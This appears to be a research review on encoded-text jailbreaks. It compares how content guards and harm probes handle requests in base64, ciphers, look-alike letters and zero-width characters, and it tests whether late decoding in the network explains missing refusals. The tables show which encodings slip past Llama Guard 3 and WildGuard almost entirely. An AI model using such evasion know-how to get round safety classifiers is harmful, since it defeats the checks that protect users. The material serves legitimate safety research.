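Having seen a prompt in plain text during training raised a probe's AUROC on the encoded version by 0.147 to 0.238 for look-alike letters, zero-width characters and similar encodings. For the unreadable encodings, the change was between −0.011 and 0.048. A probe can recognise an encoded prompt only if the network represents something specific to that prompt similarly in plain and encoded text. A researcher could therefore measure this advantage at each layer to test whether the network has recovered a prompt's content. This test wouldn't depend on the prompt being harmful.

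### Results by encoding

The table shows how many of the 100 harmful requests each guard blocked. When the requests were in plain text, the guards blocked 98 and 99 of them, but also 23 and 45 of the harmless ones.

| Encoding | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | Probe reliable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| ROT-13 | 2 | 0 | Neither |
| Caesar shifts of 3 and 7 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
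| Atbash, Vigenère and Morse code | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Reversed word order | 65 | 73 | Both |
| Zero-width characters | 83 | 71 | Both |
| Look-alike letters | 92 | 75 | Both |
| Full-width letters | 85 | 0 | Neither |
| Added combining marks | 79 | 25 | WildGuard |

The guards blocked almost nothing in base64, ROT-13 or the other ciphers, so they don't reject text just for looking encoded. But the probe was unreliable on all of these encodings, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the guards decoded them. Llama Guard 3 probably failed to decode base64 and ROT-13, since Orgad and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct couldn't read either.

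WildGuard's blocks on text encoded with combining marks are also no evidence that it responded to harmful content. It blocked 25 of the encoded harmful requests, but it also blocked 44 of 100 harmless, unencoded prompts that included the line naming that encoding.

The probe succeeded only on encodings that leave most of the spelling or the words intact. Reversing the word order doesn't change the words themselves, so the researchers treat it as a control. Zero-width characters break words up but keep their letters in order, so the task is closer to joining word fragments than to decoding ROT-13. Even with these characters, the AUROC on unseen prompts was only 0.767 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.772 for WildGuard. Probes trained and tested on plaintext scored 0.90 to 0.98 at the same layers and positions.

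Zhang and colleagues conclude that, with zero-width characters, a policy failure remains after all their checks. Out of 100 harmful requests, Llama Guard 3 represented but didn't block an average of 8.1, and WildGuard an average of 6.8. Across the random splits, the middle 95% of counts ran from 2 to 16 for Llama Guard 3 and from 2 to 14 for WildGuard, so neither range includes zero.

But zero may be the wrong comparison. A request counted as represented if the probe scored it higher than 75% of the harmless prompts in the same encoding. If the network had recovered nothing from a request, the request's score should resemble those of the harmless prompts, so it would still pass about a quarter of the time. The last column below shows how many of the unblocked requests would pass for this reason.

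| Guard | Encoding | Unblocked | Unblocked, and probe detects harm | A quarter of the unblocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Look-alike letters | 8 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Zero-width characters | 17 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Reversed word order | 35 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| WildGuard | Look-alike letters | 25 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| WildGuard | Zero-width characters | 29 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| WildGuard | Reversed word order | 27 | 2.7 | 6.8 |

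WildGuard's 6.8 is no higher than expected if it had recovered nothing from the requests it let through. Llama Guard 3's 8.1 is about twice the expected 4.3, but its range includes 4.3. Zhang and colleagues consider their counts lower bounds because a probe trained on half the prompts will miss some harm, and they report that stricter cut-offs shrank the counts without bringing any to zero. The results at stricter cut-offs would be better evidence if they came from unseen prompts, but the study held out prompts only at the 75% cut-off. The study shows that both guards represent some harmful content in text with zero-width characters, but it gives much weaker evidence that they do so in the requests they fail to block.

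The researchers also didn't test whether the verdict depends on what the probe detects. They propose deleting the probe's direction from the activations as a next experiment, to see whether the verdict changes.

### Before and after a model learns a cipher

Researchers can teach a model a cipher it can't read. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to use a cipher. They were designing probes to monitor conversations for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons, and wanted to know whether the probes would still work after this fine-tuning.

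They trained the probes on readable conversations with the original model. Then they taught the model five ciphers, using low-rank adapters of rank 64 and 1,000 training steps. For this training, they used ordinary chatbot conversations in the cipher and examples that explained how to encode and decode it. They left the probes unchanged. The table gives the AUROC of the paper's own type of probe on encoded text.

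| Cipher | Before the model learned it | After |
|---|---|---|
| Each character becomes its numeric code | 0.613 | 0.980 |
| A fixed rule reorders the letters of each word | 0.620 | 0.988 |
| Each letter becomes a pair of grid coordinates | 0.615 | 0.971 |
| Neighbouring letters swap places | 0.642 | 0.989 |
| Random letter substitution with a fixed key | 0.615 | 0.987 |

On plain text, the same probe scored 0.999. Three other types of probe gave similar results, from 0.57 to 0.67 before the training and from 0.96 to 0.99 after it. (The paper's headline figure of 98.85% matches the score of one of these on the swapped letters.)

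The probe's training data contained no ciphered examples, so this result is the clearest evidence so far that a chat model can recover the content of ciphered text in roughly the form it uses for readable text.

The scores before training are well above 0.5, although He and colleagues describe them as near chance. They conclude from the probes that the original model couldn't interpret the ciphers, but they report no separate decoding test. The above-chance scores could come from something as simple as length, which alone gave 0.654 in JailbreakBench. Swapping neighbouring letters gave the highest scores for three of the four types of probe, perhaps because it changes the text least and the original model could already read some of it.

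The scores after training may reflect the topic of a conversation more than the harm in it. The paper's main biology test set compares attacks with 11,000 harmless chats sampled from a general collection. Few of those chats are likely to be about pathogens, so a probe could do well by detecting biology. The plaintext score of 0.999 suggests that the cipher test was similarly easy. In another test, the researchers wrote harmless prompts, such as crossword clues and questions about word origins, that mentioned alarming biological terms, and every type of probe did worse. The distinction between topic and harm matters a lot for refusal, but less for single-pass decoding, because the model has to decode part of a message to recover even its topic.

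Another control would be to test each adapter on the four ciphers it wasn't trained on. If the probe's score rose only for the cipher the model had learned, the increase would have to come from reading that cipher, not from a general effect of the extra training.

He and colleagues can't say where in the network the content appeared, because their probe combines the activations from all layers into one long vector. It also combines positions, averaging its scores over 16-token windows and then averaging the eight highest-scoring windows in the conversation. The paper reports one score per conversation, with none for the user's request alone. A strong signal could therefore come from the first quarter of the network while the model reads the request, or from a much later layer after it has begun to reply.

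### A probe that needed ciphered examples

Another study seems to contradict this one. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) found that a probe trained only on plain text had limited ability to detect harm in ciphered text. Adding one family of ciphers to the training data greatly improved the probe, and each further family helped a little more.

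The experiments used fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some had learned a cipher, and others had learned an ordinary skill such as following instructions or answering questions about proteins. A linear probe detected harmful requests from the last token's activations after layer 32 of 80, a relative depth of 0.40. When its training data included several ciphers, the probe correctly classified 96.8% of harmful requests written in a random letter substitution with a new key. It also caught 99.5% of those written in a grid cipher, although its training data included no cipher from that family.

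The negative examples are a more likely explanation for the disagreement than the choice of ciphers. Both studies used numeric character codes, a grid cipher and random letter substitutions, and one substitution, WALNUT50, appears in both under the same name. Youstra and colleagues included no harmless ciphered requests. In their main training procedure, the harmful examples are ciphered requests to models that had learned a cipher, and the harmless ones are readable requests to models that hadn't. A probe could separate them perfectly by learning to treat ciphered text as harmful.

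Such a probe would also improve sharply after training on its first cipher family and work on ciphers it had not seen. Encoded text is easy to recognise, even from the number of characters per token. Youstra and colleagues also tried an unmodified commercial model as a monitor and instructed it to flag encoded content. It flagged every harmful request in the letter, grid and number ciphers, but it could have done so without decoding them.

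Two of the study's other results fit this explanation. The researchers removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first 100 directions all separated the classes almost perfectly. The researchers interpret this as harm occupying many dimensions, but a difference in format could also be detectable along that many directions. They also shifted the model's activations along some of these directions while it answered a sample harmful request. A large shift along the first direction weakened the model's refusal whether the shift was positive or negative. If the direction simply measured harm, opposite shifts would probably have opposite effects, so the shifts may just have disrupted the model.

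This explains why adding ciphers helped, but not why the probe trained on plain text did poorly. Part of the reason may be that the two papers use different metrics. Youstra and colleagues report accuracy, which depends on a fixed cut-off, while He and colleagues report AUROC, which depends only on how the requests are ranked. Suppose a probe labels requests scoring above 0.5 as harmful, and on ciphered text it scores harmful requests from 0.30 to 0.45 and harmless ones from 0.05 to 0.20. Its AUROC is 1, the maximum, but it detects none of the harmful requests.

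Harm probes can change their decisions even when a prompt stays readable. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted harm probes to sparse-autoencoder features, froze them, and then changed the prompts in six ways, such as adding an unrelated sentence, putting the request in a template, adding punctuation or replacing a word. The probes' AUROC stayed above 0.90 under every change, but 4.2% to 9.5% of their decisions flipped. None of the changes encoded the text, so the study doesn't test decoding. An encoding changes a prompt far more, so a cut-off chosen on plain text could fail badly even if the model decodes every word.

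The models' training differed too. He and colleagues taught models their ciphers with ordinary conversations. Youstra and colleagues added a second stage that trained the model to comply with harmful requests in the cipher, because they wanted to detect models trained this way. That stage could have weakened the harmfulness signal for ciphered requests or moved it to other directions. The probes also had different chances of finding a signal, since one used a single layer at one token and the other used every layer across many tokens.

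The two results are therefore compatible. The model that learned its ciphers from ordinary conversations evidently represented some decoded content much as it represents plaintext. The models trained to comply with ciphered requests may have done the same, but Youstra and colleagues' test can't show whether they did. A researcher could find out by giving one of those models encoded harmful and harmless requests on the same topics and measuring the AUROC of the probe trained on plain text.

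### Which layers the probes used

| | Models | Layers | Token positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard | All 32 tested separately, best score reported without its layer | End of the encoded text or end of the prompt |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | All combined in one probe | Eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens |
| Youstra and colleagues | Fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Layer 32 of 80, with a comparison of other layers | Last token |
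| Mei and Ma | Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B | Layer 17 in Gemma and 24 in Llama | Last token of the target phrase |

Only Youstra and colleagues describe how a probe's performance on ciphers varied across layers. Most of the middle layers worked about equally well, with layer 32 slightly the best. Performance dropped only in the very first and last layers.

This doesn't show that the model decodes ciphers in its early layers. The probe's training data had no harmless ciphered text, so the probe could succeed just by recognising that text is encoded. Even a one-layer model can do that with base64.

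Mei and Ma chose their layers by how well probes performed on unchanged prompts, which doesn't show where the information first appears.

The best way to measure depth is to combine the models of He and colleagues with the controls of Zhang and colleagues. A researcher would take Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after it learns a cipher, fit a separate plaintext probe at each layer, and test each probe on unseen harmful and harmless requests that share a topic and a cipher. The activations would come from the last token of the encoded request. Suppose the AUROC passes 0.85 at layer 9 for plain text and at layer 15 for ciphered text, but stays near 0.6 for ciphered text in the model that hasn't learned the cipher. The cipher would then have delayed the harmfulness signal by six layers, or 0.19 of the network's depth.

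Even this design could make decoding look later than it is. The layer-12 probe is trained on readable text at layer 12, where the model may already have moved from recognising words to preparing a reply. If the model has only just decoded a ciphered word at layer 12, its activations might look more like those for a readable word at layer 6, so the layer-12 probe would miss content that the layer-6 probe would detect. The researcher should therefore also apply each layer's probe to activations from every other layer. If the plaintext probe from layer 6 is consistently the best match for ciphered text at layer 12, the model is processing the cipher in the same way as plain text, but six layers later.

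## Whether late decoding explains missing refusals

A harm detector can show that a network contains the content of an encoded request. The late-decoding hypothesis goes further, because it says that this content arrives too late and that its lateness is the reason the model doesn't refuse. Written out as an argument, it has four premises:

1. The model recovers the plaintext of the request in a single pass, without writing it out.
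2. It recovers the plaintext at a greater depth than the one at which it normally works out that a request is harmful.
3. The remaining layers can't make up for the delay.
4. The delay causes the missing refusal, so the model would have refused if the same content had arrived earlier.

Premises 2 and 3 together amount to the claim that *e*, the emergence depth of the plaintext, is greater than *r*, the last layer at which information about harm can still cause a refusal. Premise 2 alone doesn't establish this, because *r* may be much later than the layer where harm first becomes detectable.

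Three searches of preprints in October 2026 found no study that measured decoding depth and refusal on the same encoded prompts. The evidence for each premise therefore comes from different models, and often from unencoded text.

### Do refusals go missing?

The argument assumes that models understand and answer some requests when they are encoded but refuse the same requests in plain text. The small open models that researchers usually inspect do this less reliably than one might expect.

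*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. The encoded requests used look-alike letters from other alphabets, inside a template that described the text as encoded and asked the model to work with it. The paper also put the readable requests in the same template, which separates the template's effect from that of the characters. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of harmless ones.

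| Model | Plain text | Readable text in the template | Look-alike letters in the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 93 / 10 | 99 / 83 | 98 / 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 93 / 11 | 92 / 12 | 88 / 33 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 96 / 16 | 98 / 46 | 93 / 50 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 37 / 1 | 60 / 12 | 91 / 64 |

All four models still refused most of the harmful requests written in look-alike letters, and Mistral refused far more of them than it did in plain text. But the models also refused many more harmless requests. Llama refused almost everything, so its refusals no longer depended on whether the request was harmful. A study that sent only harmful requests would have recorded a 98% refusal rate and missed that Llama was refusing harmless requests too.

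The paper found a different pattern with Unicode's mathematical bold letters, as in 𝐯𝐢𝐨𝐥𝐢𝐧. Tülu-3-8B refused only 44% of the harmful requests in bold letters and 6% of the harmless ones. Llama refused 59% of the harmful requests and 41% of the harmless ones. Both models could decode this text every time when asked, so Tülu's result is close to the case the hypothesis describes. However, the paper reports only refusals, and some of the other replies may have been useless. Bold letters are also a very light encoding, which a model might decode in its first few layers.

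For base64, the best evidence comes from the two larger Qwen2.5 models that Orgad and colleagues tested. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how far it complied with a harmful request and how specific it was. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 0.139 on base64 requests and 0.088 on the same kinds of request in plain English. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 0.112 and 0.095, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Base64 did little to get harmful answers out of either model. The low scores don't show that the models refused, since a reply that misread the request would also score near zero. The late-decoding hypothesis would have to explain the roughly one-fifth of base64 replies that scored above 0.3, which produced most of the average.

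### Decoding in a single pass

Premise 1 is true of only some models. The Llama model that learned five ciphers from ordinary conversations evidently recovered the content of enciphered text inside the network, since a probe trained on plain text could detect it. But none of the four models in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* could read base64, so late decoding can't explain how they respond to base64 requests.

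Decoding ability doesn't establish the premise either, because the paper measured it by having the models write out the plaintext, and a model that can do this may not recover the meaning before it starts writing. If a model writes out a harmful request in plain English and then answers it, late decoding isn't a good explanation for the answer, because all the usual layers can process the written words.

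### Decoding after the harm computation

Premise 2 compares two depths, and neither is well established. The only layer-by-layer results on plaintext in a large chat model come from a model that was writing ROT-13. One measure peaked a quarter of the way through the layers, and another peaked nearly three-quarters of the way through. Estimates of the depth for harm range from the first layer to well past the middle.

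The representation of harm may also develop over many layers instead of appearing at one. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measured how far the activations for readable prompts pointed along a harm direction. The average rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32 for harmful prompts and stayed near zero for harmless ones. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) found a similar pattern with a refusal direction. Activations for harmful prompts were already closer to that direction than those for harmless prompts in early layers, and their similarity to it increased until the layer from which the researchers had taken the direction.

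Part of this growth may come from the method. Vectors from layer 12 tend to resemble a direction taken from layer 14 more than vectors from layer 3 do, even if the network has the same information at layers 3 and 12. The average similarity can also rise steadily when the similarity for each prompt jumps suddenly at a different layer.

But if the signal builds up over many layers, a late start would weaken it without removing it. Suppose refusal needs a signal of strength 10 and each layer after decoding adds 1. In a 32-layer model, the signal would reach 26 by the last layer for a request decoded at layer 6, and 12 for one decoded at layer 20. The model would refuse both. For a request decoded at layer 25, the signal would reach only 7, and the model would answer. Refusals should then become less frequent as decoding gets later, and refusals of borderline requests should disappear before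 refusals of blatant ones. A study could check this without knowing *r* by comparing the emergence depths of encoded requests that the model refuses with those of requests that it answers.

### Whether later layers can make up for the delay

If only a few layers can trigger refusal of harmful requests, the model must decode the text by those layers in order to refuse. Orgad and colleagues report that they localised refusal to a small range of consecutive layers, whereas producing harmful answers involved a wider spread of layers. This supports premise 3, provided that the refusal layers come before the layer where the model recovers the meaning of encoded text.

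Other results suggest that the upper layers have some capacity to compensate for a missing early signal. When *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* removed certain features from early layers, previously inactive features in a later layer became active and contributed to refusal. A network with such a backup might refuse a request even if the usual early signal never appeared. However, the prompts were readable, so the remaining early-layer features could still activate the backup. Encoded text might not activate it.

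In *SafeDepth*, skipping one upper layer could turn a refusal into compliance, and in one case running a layer that the model had been skipping turned a harmful answer into a refusal. He et al. compared seven jailbreak methods and likewise traced the suppression of refusal to a small set of components in deeper layers. So the upper layers affect refusal, although they may do so only by passing on a signal from lower layers.

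If a model decodes a harmful request at layer 24 and starts to answer, it could still stop partway through. Once it has written a few readable words about the subject, its early layers can process them, so it could detect the harm.

*HARC* (2026), a paper on making refusals more robust, looked for this kind of recovery in readable jailbreaks. It measured harmfulness and refusal signals in the prompt and then in the reply. In DAN, a role-play jailbreak, the refusal signal was weak in the prompt but the harmfulness signal was intact. In PAIR, where other language models refine the wording of a request, the refusal signal was present but the harmfulness signal pointed the wrong way. Both signals recovered strongly during the replies to both jailbreaks. When a jailbreak succeeded, the model kept answering anyway because, according to the paper, the prompt had already committed it to comply.

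A third method, CodeAttack, presents the request as a programming task. It is the closest of the three to an encoding, because the request itself takes an unfamiliar form. It weakened both signals until the prompts looked much like harmless ones, and the signals recovered only partly during the reply. This suggests that a model doesn't easily correct itself once it has begun to answer. But this delay is across tokens, while premise 3 concerns a delay across layers. *HARC* also didn't test encoded text.

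### Rival explanations

Even if the first three premises were true of some model, its missing refusals could have another cause. The table lists the late-decoding hypothesis and its rivals, along with what a researcher should find at the end of an encoded request if each one is correct.

| Explanation | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late decoding | No plaintext content | None, or scattered fragments | Plaintext content appears, with little refusal signal |
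| No decoding | No plaintext content | None | None, and the reply misses the point |
| Decoded in time, but in a form that safety training didn't cover | No plaintext content | Plaintext content appears, with a weak or unfamiliar harmfulness signal | The model prepares an answer |
| Harm represented, refusal not triggered | No plaintext content | Plaintext content and a clear harmfulness signal | Little refusal signal |
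| Surrounding instructions compete with refusal | Only the readable instructions have an effect | Plaintext content, a harmfulness signal and perhaps some refusal signal | The push to comply outweighs refusal |

The middle layers matter most for testing whether late decoding explains missing refusals. Probing the late layers can't distinguish late decoding from decoding in time to refuse, because both leave plaintext content there. In the early layers, all the explanations predict much the same result.

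**No decoding** is the simplest rival explanation and probably the right one for many small models, which can't refuse a request for its content if they can't read it. But a model that can't read a request doesn't always comply. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Mistral couldn't decode any of the bold text, yet it refused all of it, whether harmful or harmless.

Decoding the text first can restore refusals, but this doesn't show whether late decoding was why they were missing. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of content guards, describe a 2025 system called DecipherGuard that repairs many of a guard's failures by decoding the prompt before the guard classifies it. This would help equally whether the guard never decodes the text, decodes it late, or was trained only on plain English.

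Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt introduced the term **mismatched generalization** in *Jailbroken* (2023) and gave base64 as an example. A model learns a wide range of skills in pretraining, but its safety training covers a narrower range of text. As a result, the model understands some requests that it hasn't learned to refuse.

Taken broadly, mismatched generalization is compatible with late decoding. It describes which requests the model fails to refuse, and late decoding could be the reason that safety training doesn't work on them. The competing explanation is the narrower claim that the model decodes the request early enough to refuse it, but in a form that its safety training never connected to refusal. For instance, the decoded request might occupy slightly different directions in the residual stream from the same request in plain text.

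The two versions have different consequences for safety training. If the model has decoded the content by layer *r*, a modest number of encoded examples should teach it to use that content when deciding whether to refuse. If it decodes the content after layer *r*, training would have to make decoding happen earlier or the refusal decision happen later, which may be harder. The difference is one of degree, because training can change the layers at which both happen.

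The Tülu results give some indirect support to the narrower claim. Tülu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct start from the same pretrained model, so they probably learned to read unusual characters in the same way and at similar depths. But when harmless requests were written in look-alike letters, Tülu refused half of them and Llama refused nearly all. Their later training must have caused this difference.

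Tülu's developers also released the model at three stages of that later training, and *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* tested each one. The paper's main measure is the harm gap, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones.

| Stage of training | Harm gap in plain text | Harm gap in look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating example replies | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| After learning from preferences between replies | 0.79 | 0.29 |
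| After reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 0.46 |

By the end of the later training, the harm gap had grown by 0.25 in plain text and by 0.26 in look-alike letters, so the training carried over to the encoded requests. The gap remained about 0.35 larger in plain text. If the model simply decoded look-alike letters too late to refuse, one wouldn't expect their harm gap to more than double without any change to the pretraining. This evidence is only suggestive, since nobody measured whether the layers involved had moved, and most of the improvement came from fewer refusals of harmless requests. The paper withdrew an explanation based on probes and leaves open whether the information about harm is lost or just unused.

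Models can represent a prompt as harmful and still not refuse it, even when the text is readable. In *SafeDepth*, a probe at layer 20 already classified 62 of 200 harmful prompts as harmful, but the model answered those 62 anyway. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. The content guard results hint more weakly at the same failure for text with invisible characters.

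These cases show that a missing refusal doesn't imply that the model decoded the request late. They also suggest that a study of encoded text should compare the harmfulness signal at layer 12 for encoded requests that the model answers and those it refuses. If the signal is equally strong in both groups, a delay in decoding can't explain why the model refuses only some of them.

**Competing instructions.** According to He and colleagues, Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of jailbreaks, mismatched generalization and competing objectives. In the second, a model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. Encoded requests usually come with instructions to decode the text, answer in a certain style or reply in the same code, and any of these might make the model more likely to comply.

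The template did not reduce refusals of readable harmful requests, as it should have done if its instructions competed with refusal. The refusal rate for these requests stayed within a percentage point of the plain-text rate in Qwen and rose in the other three models, most of all in Mistral. In Llama, the template alone raised refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%. Instructions can evidently change refusal rates a great deal. This template made the models more cautious, but one that put more pressure on them to comply could have the opposite effect, so every study of encoded requests needs to test readable requests in its own template as a control.

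### The back-patching precedent

The closest precedent for premise 4 is *Hopping Too Late*, which tests models on two-step questions. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. The researchers collected questions for which a model could answer each step separately but failed when the steps were combined, so missing knowledge couldn't explain the failures.

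They then used a method that they call back-patching:

1. Run the question and save the vector at one token after a late layer.
2. Run the same question again and insert that vector at the same token, at an earlier layer.
3. Let the layers above continue as usual, and read the answer.

The inserted vector passes through some layers twice. If it already represents Lennon, the layers that ran before Lennon was identified can now use that information. The researchers tried this at the last word of the first step ("Imagine") and the last word of the question ("is").

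| Model | Failed questions | Repaired at "Imagine" | Repaired at "is" | Layer where the first answer appears, right / wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 351 | 41% | 42% | 8.9 / 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 32% | 36% | 7.7 / 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 371 | 39% | 47% | 8.9 / 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 595 | 57% | 58% | 27.1 / 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66% | 56% | 5.4 / 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63% | 62% | 5.0 / 6.3 |

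Luck may explain some of the high repair rates, because a question counts as repaired if any pair of layers gives the right answer. A 32-layer model has about 500 such pairs, and an 80-layer model has more than 3,000. The researchers say that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which pair will work. Correct answers stayed correct in every model, but the same rule almost guarantees this, because only one pair has to leave the answer unchanged.

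The last column tests lateness more directly. If models fail because the first answer comes too late, that answer should appear in a later layer when they fail. It did in four of the six models. LLaMA 3 8B fits the explanation best, with a delay of three layers, while the delay in LLaMA 2 7B was only 0.2 layers. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the first answer appeared slightly earlier when the model failed. *Layer-Order Inversion* also argues that the inserted vector helps by strengthening a weak memory, in which case even a successful repair is weak evidence about timing.

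Vision-language models offer a second precedent, which is closer in one way: they have to turn an image into something their language layers can use, much as a model reading ROT-13 has to turn letters into words. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) tested 14 such models on factual questions about things shown in images. Eleven recalled facts less well than the text-only models they were built from. The models with the largest losses that the paper examined identified the object after the layers that normally recall facts about it. Inserting the text-only model's representation of the object improved recall, as did letting the model reason in writing before answering.

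Back-patching also helped with images. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) moved late image representations back to earlier layers, which raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average but closed only about 32% of the gap between images and text.

Other evidence suggests that image input can be usable in early layers. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) moved activations in the opposite direction, from layers 2–4 of Qwen2-VL-2B to layers 25–27. Doing this for image tokens hardly changed the model's output (a KL divergence of 0.009), while doing it for text tokens changed the output drastically (11.4). The layers in between apparently did little to the image tokens that the answer depended on. An unusual form of input can therefore be usable early in one model and late in another, so whether ciphertext is usable early or late has to be tested.

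### Back-patching an encoded request

A researcher could run the test without any harmful text. The model would first learn, from plain-English examples only, to decline all questions about violins. It would also need to be able to read ROT-13. The researcher would then ask it:

`Pna Aben cynl gur ivbyva?`

Suppose the model declines to answer "Can Nora play the violin?" in English but gives a sensible answer to the ROT-13 version without writing out the plaintext. The sensible answer shows that the model has clearly read the question. To test whether late decoding explains the missing refusal, the researcher would save the vector at the last letter of "ivbyva" after layer 20, insert it at layer 8 and see whether the model now declines.

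If moving the word's representation from layer 20 to layer 8 makes the model refuse, this is evidence for late decoding. The other explanations predict no change. If the model never decoded the word, there would be nothing useful at layer 20 to move. If it decoded the word in time but in an unfamiliar form, the representation would still have that form at layer 8. If a competing instruction prevented the refusal, moving the representation wouldn't remove that instruction.

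Several controls would make a positive result convincing:

- The researcher should choose the pair of layers on half of the questions and report results on the other half. This avoids the problem of trying 500 pairs and counting any success.
- Questions about trumpets should get the same treatment. If the model starts declining those as well, back-patching has made it generally reluctant or confused.
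- The researcher should also strengthen the word at layer 20 without moving it. If doubling the "violin" direction there restores refusals just as well, the signal was too weak, and its timing wasn't the problem. This is the objection that *Layer-Order Inversion* raises.
- The same vector should go into a plain-English question about trumpets, to check that it can cause a refusal at layer 8 at all.

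Adding the plain-English direction for "violin" to the model's activations on the encoded question, one layer at a time, would also estimate *r*. If the model declines when the direction is added at layers up to 18 but not at later layers, *r* is about 18. A probe could then locate *e* on the same questions. For the hypothesis to hold, *e* must exceed 18 for the questions the model answers. The evidence for it would be much stronger if *e* were also lower for the questions the model declines.

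A negative result would be harder to interpret, because back-patching could fail even if the hypothesis were true. The vector from layer 20 may encode information in a way that layer 8 can't use. Inserting the vector from the plain-English question instead, as *Too Late to Recall* did with objects, would partly avoid this problem.

### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

One study has intervened on a model that was reading base64 requests. Orgad and colleagues looked for the individual weights that help a model to produce harmful answers, and then set those weights to zero. They began with harmful answers to plain-text requests, which they got from a version of each model that could no longer refuse. For each weight W, they computed

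score = W × ∂L/∂W,

where L is the loss, which is low when the model finds the harmful answer likely. If a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of −0.2, its score is −0.1, and setting it to zero should raise the loss by about 0.1. Weights with strongly negative scores therefore support the harmful answer. The researchers left alone any that also mattered for ordinary tasks. They removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or very roughly 100,000 in a 14-billion-parameter model.

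The pruned models gave far fewer harmful answers to base64 requests.

| Model | Average harm score, before → after | Replies scoring above 0.3, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.139 → 0.016 | 20.9% → 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.112 → 0.027 | 17.8% → 3.1% |

The researchers chose the weights using only readable text, so the effect on base64 suggests that a model answers an encoded harmful request with much the same machinery it uses for a plain one. Removing random weights of similar size didn't have this effect on harmful answers in the paper's main tests.

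But the result doesn't show when the model decodes the request. The method selects weights by their influence on the answer, and these weights would matter whether the meaning of the request emerged at layer 5 or layer 40. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, at least when the researchers started the reply to get past a refusal. Pruning therefore seems to have damaged the models' ability to produce harmful answers but left their understanding of harm mostly intact. Some of the drop could also come from the models becoming worse at reading base64, since the benchmarks of general ability didn't test decoding.

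The pruned models could still help test the hypothesis, because pruning also made them refuse more readily. A low harm score could mean a refusal, a garbled reply or a misreading, so the first step would be to sort the base64 replies into these groups. If a pruned model refuses harmful base64 requests but answers harmless ones on the same topics, it must have recovered enough of the content, early enough, to refuse because of the harm. If the original model decodes base64 at the same depth, late decoding alone can't explain its missing refusals.
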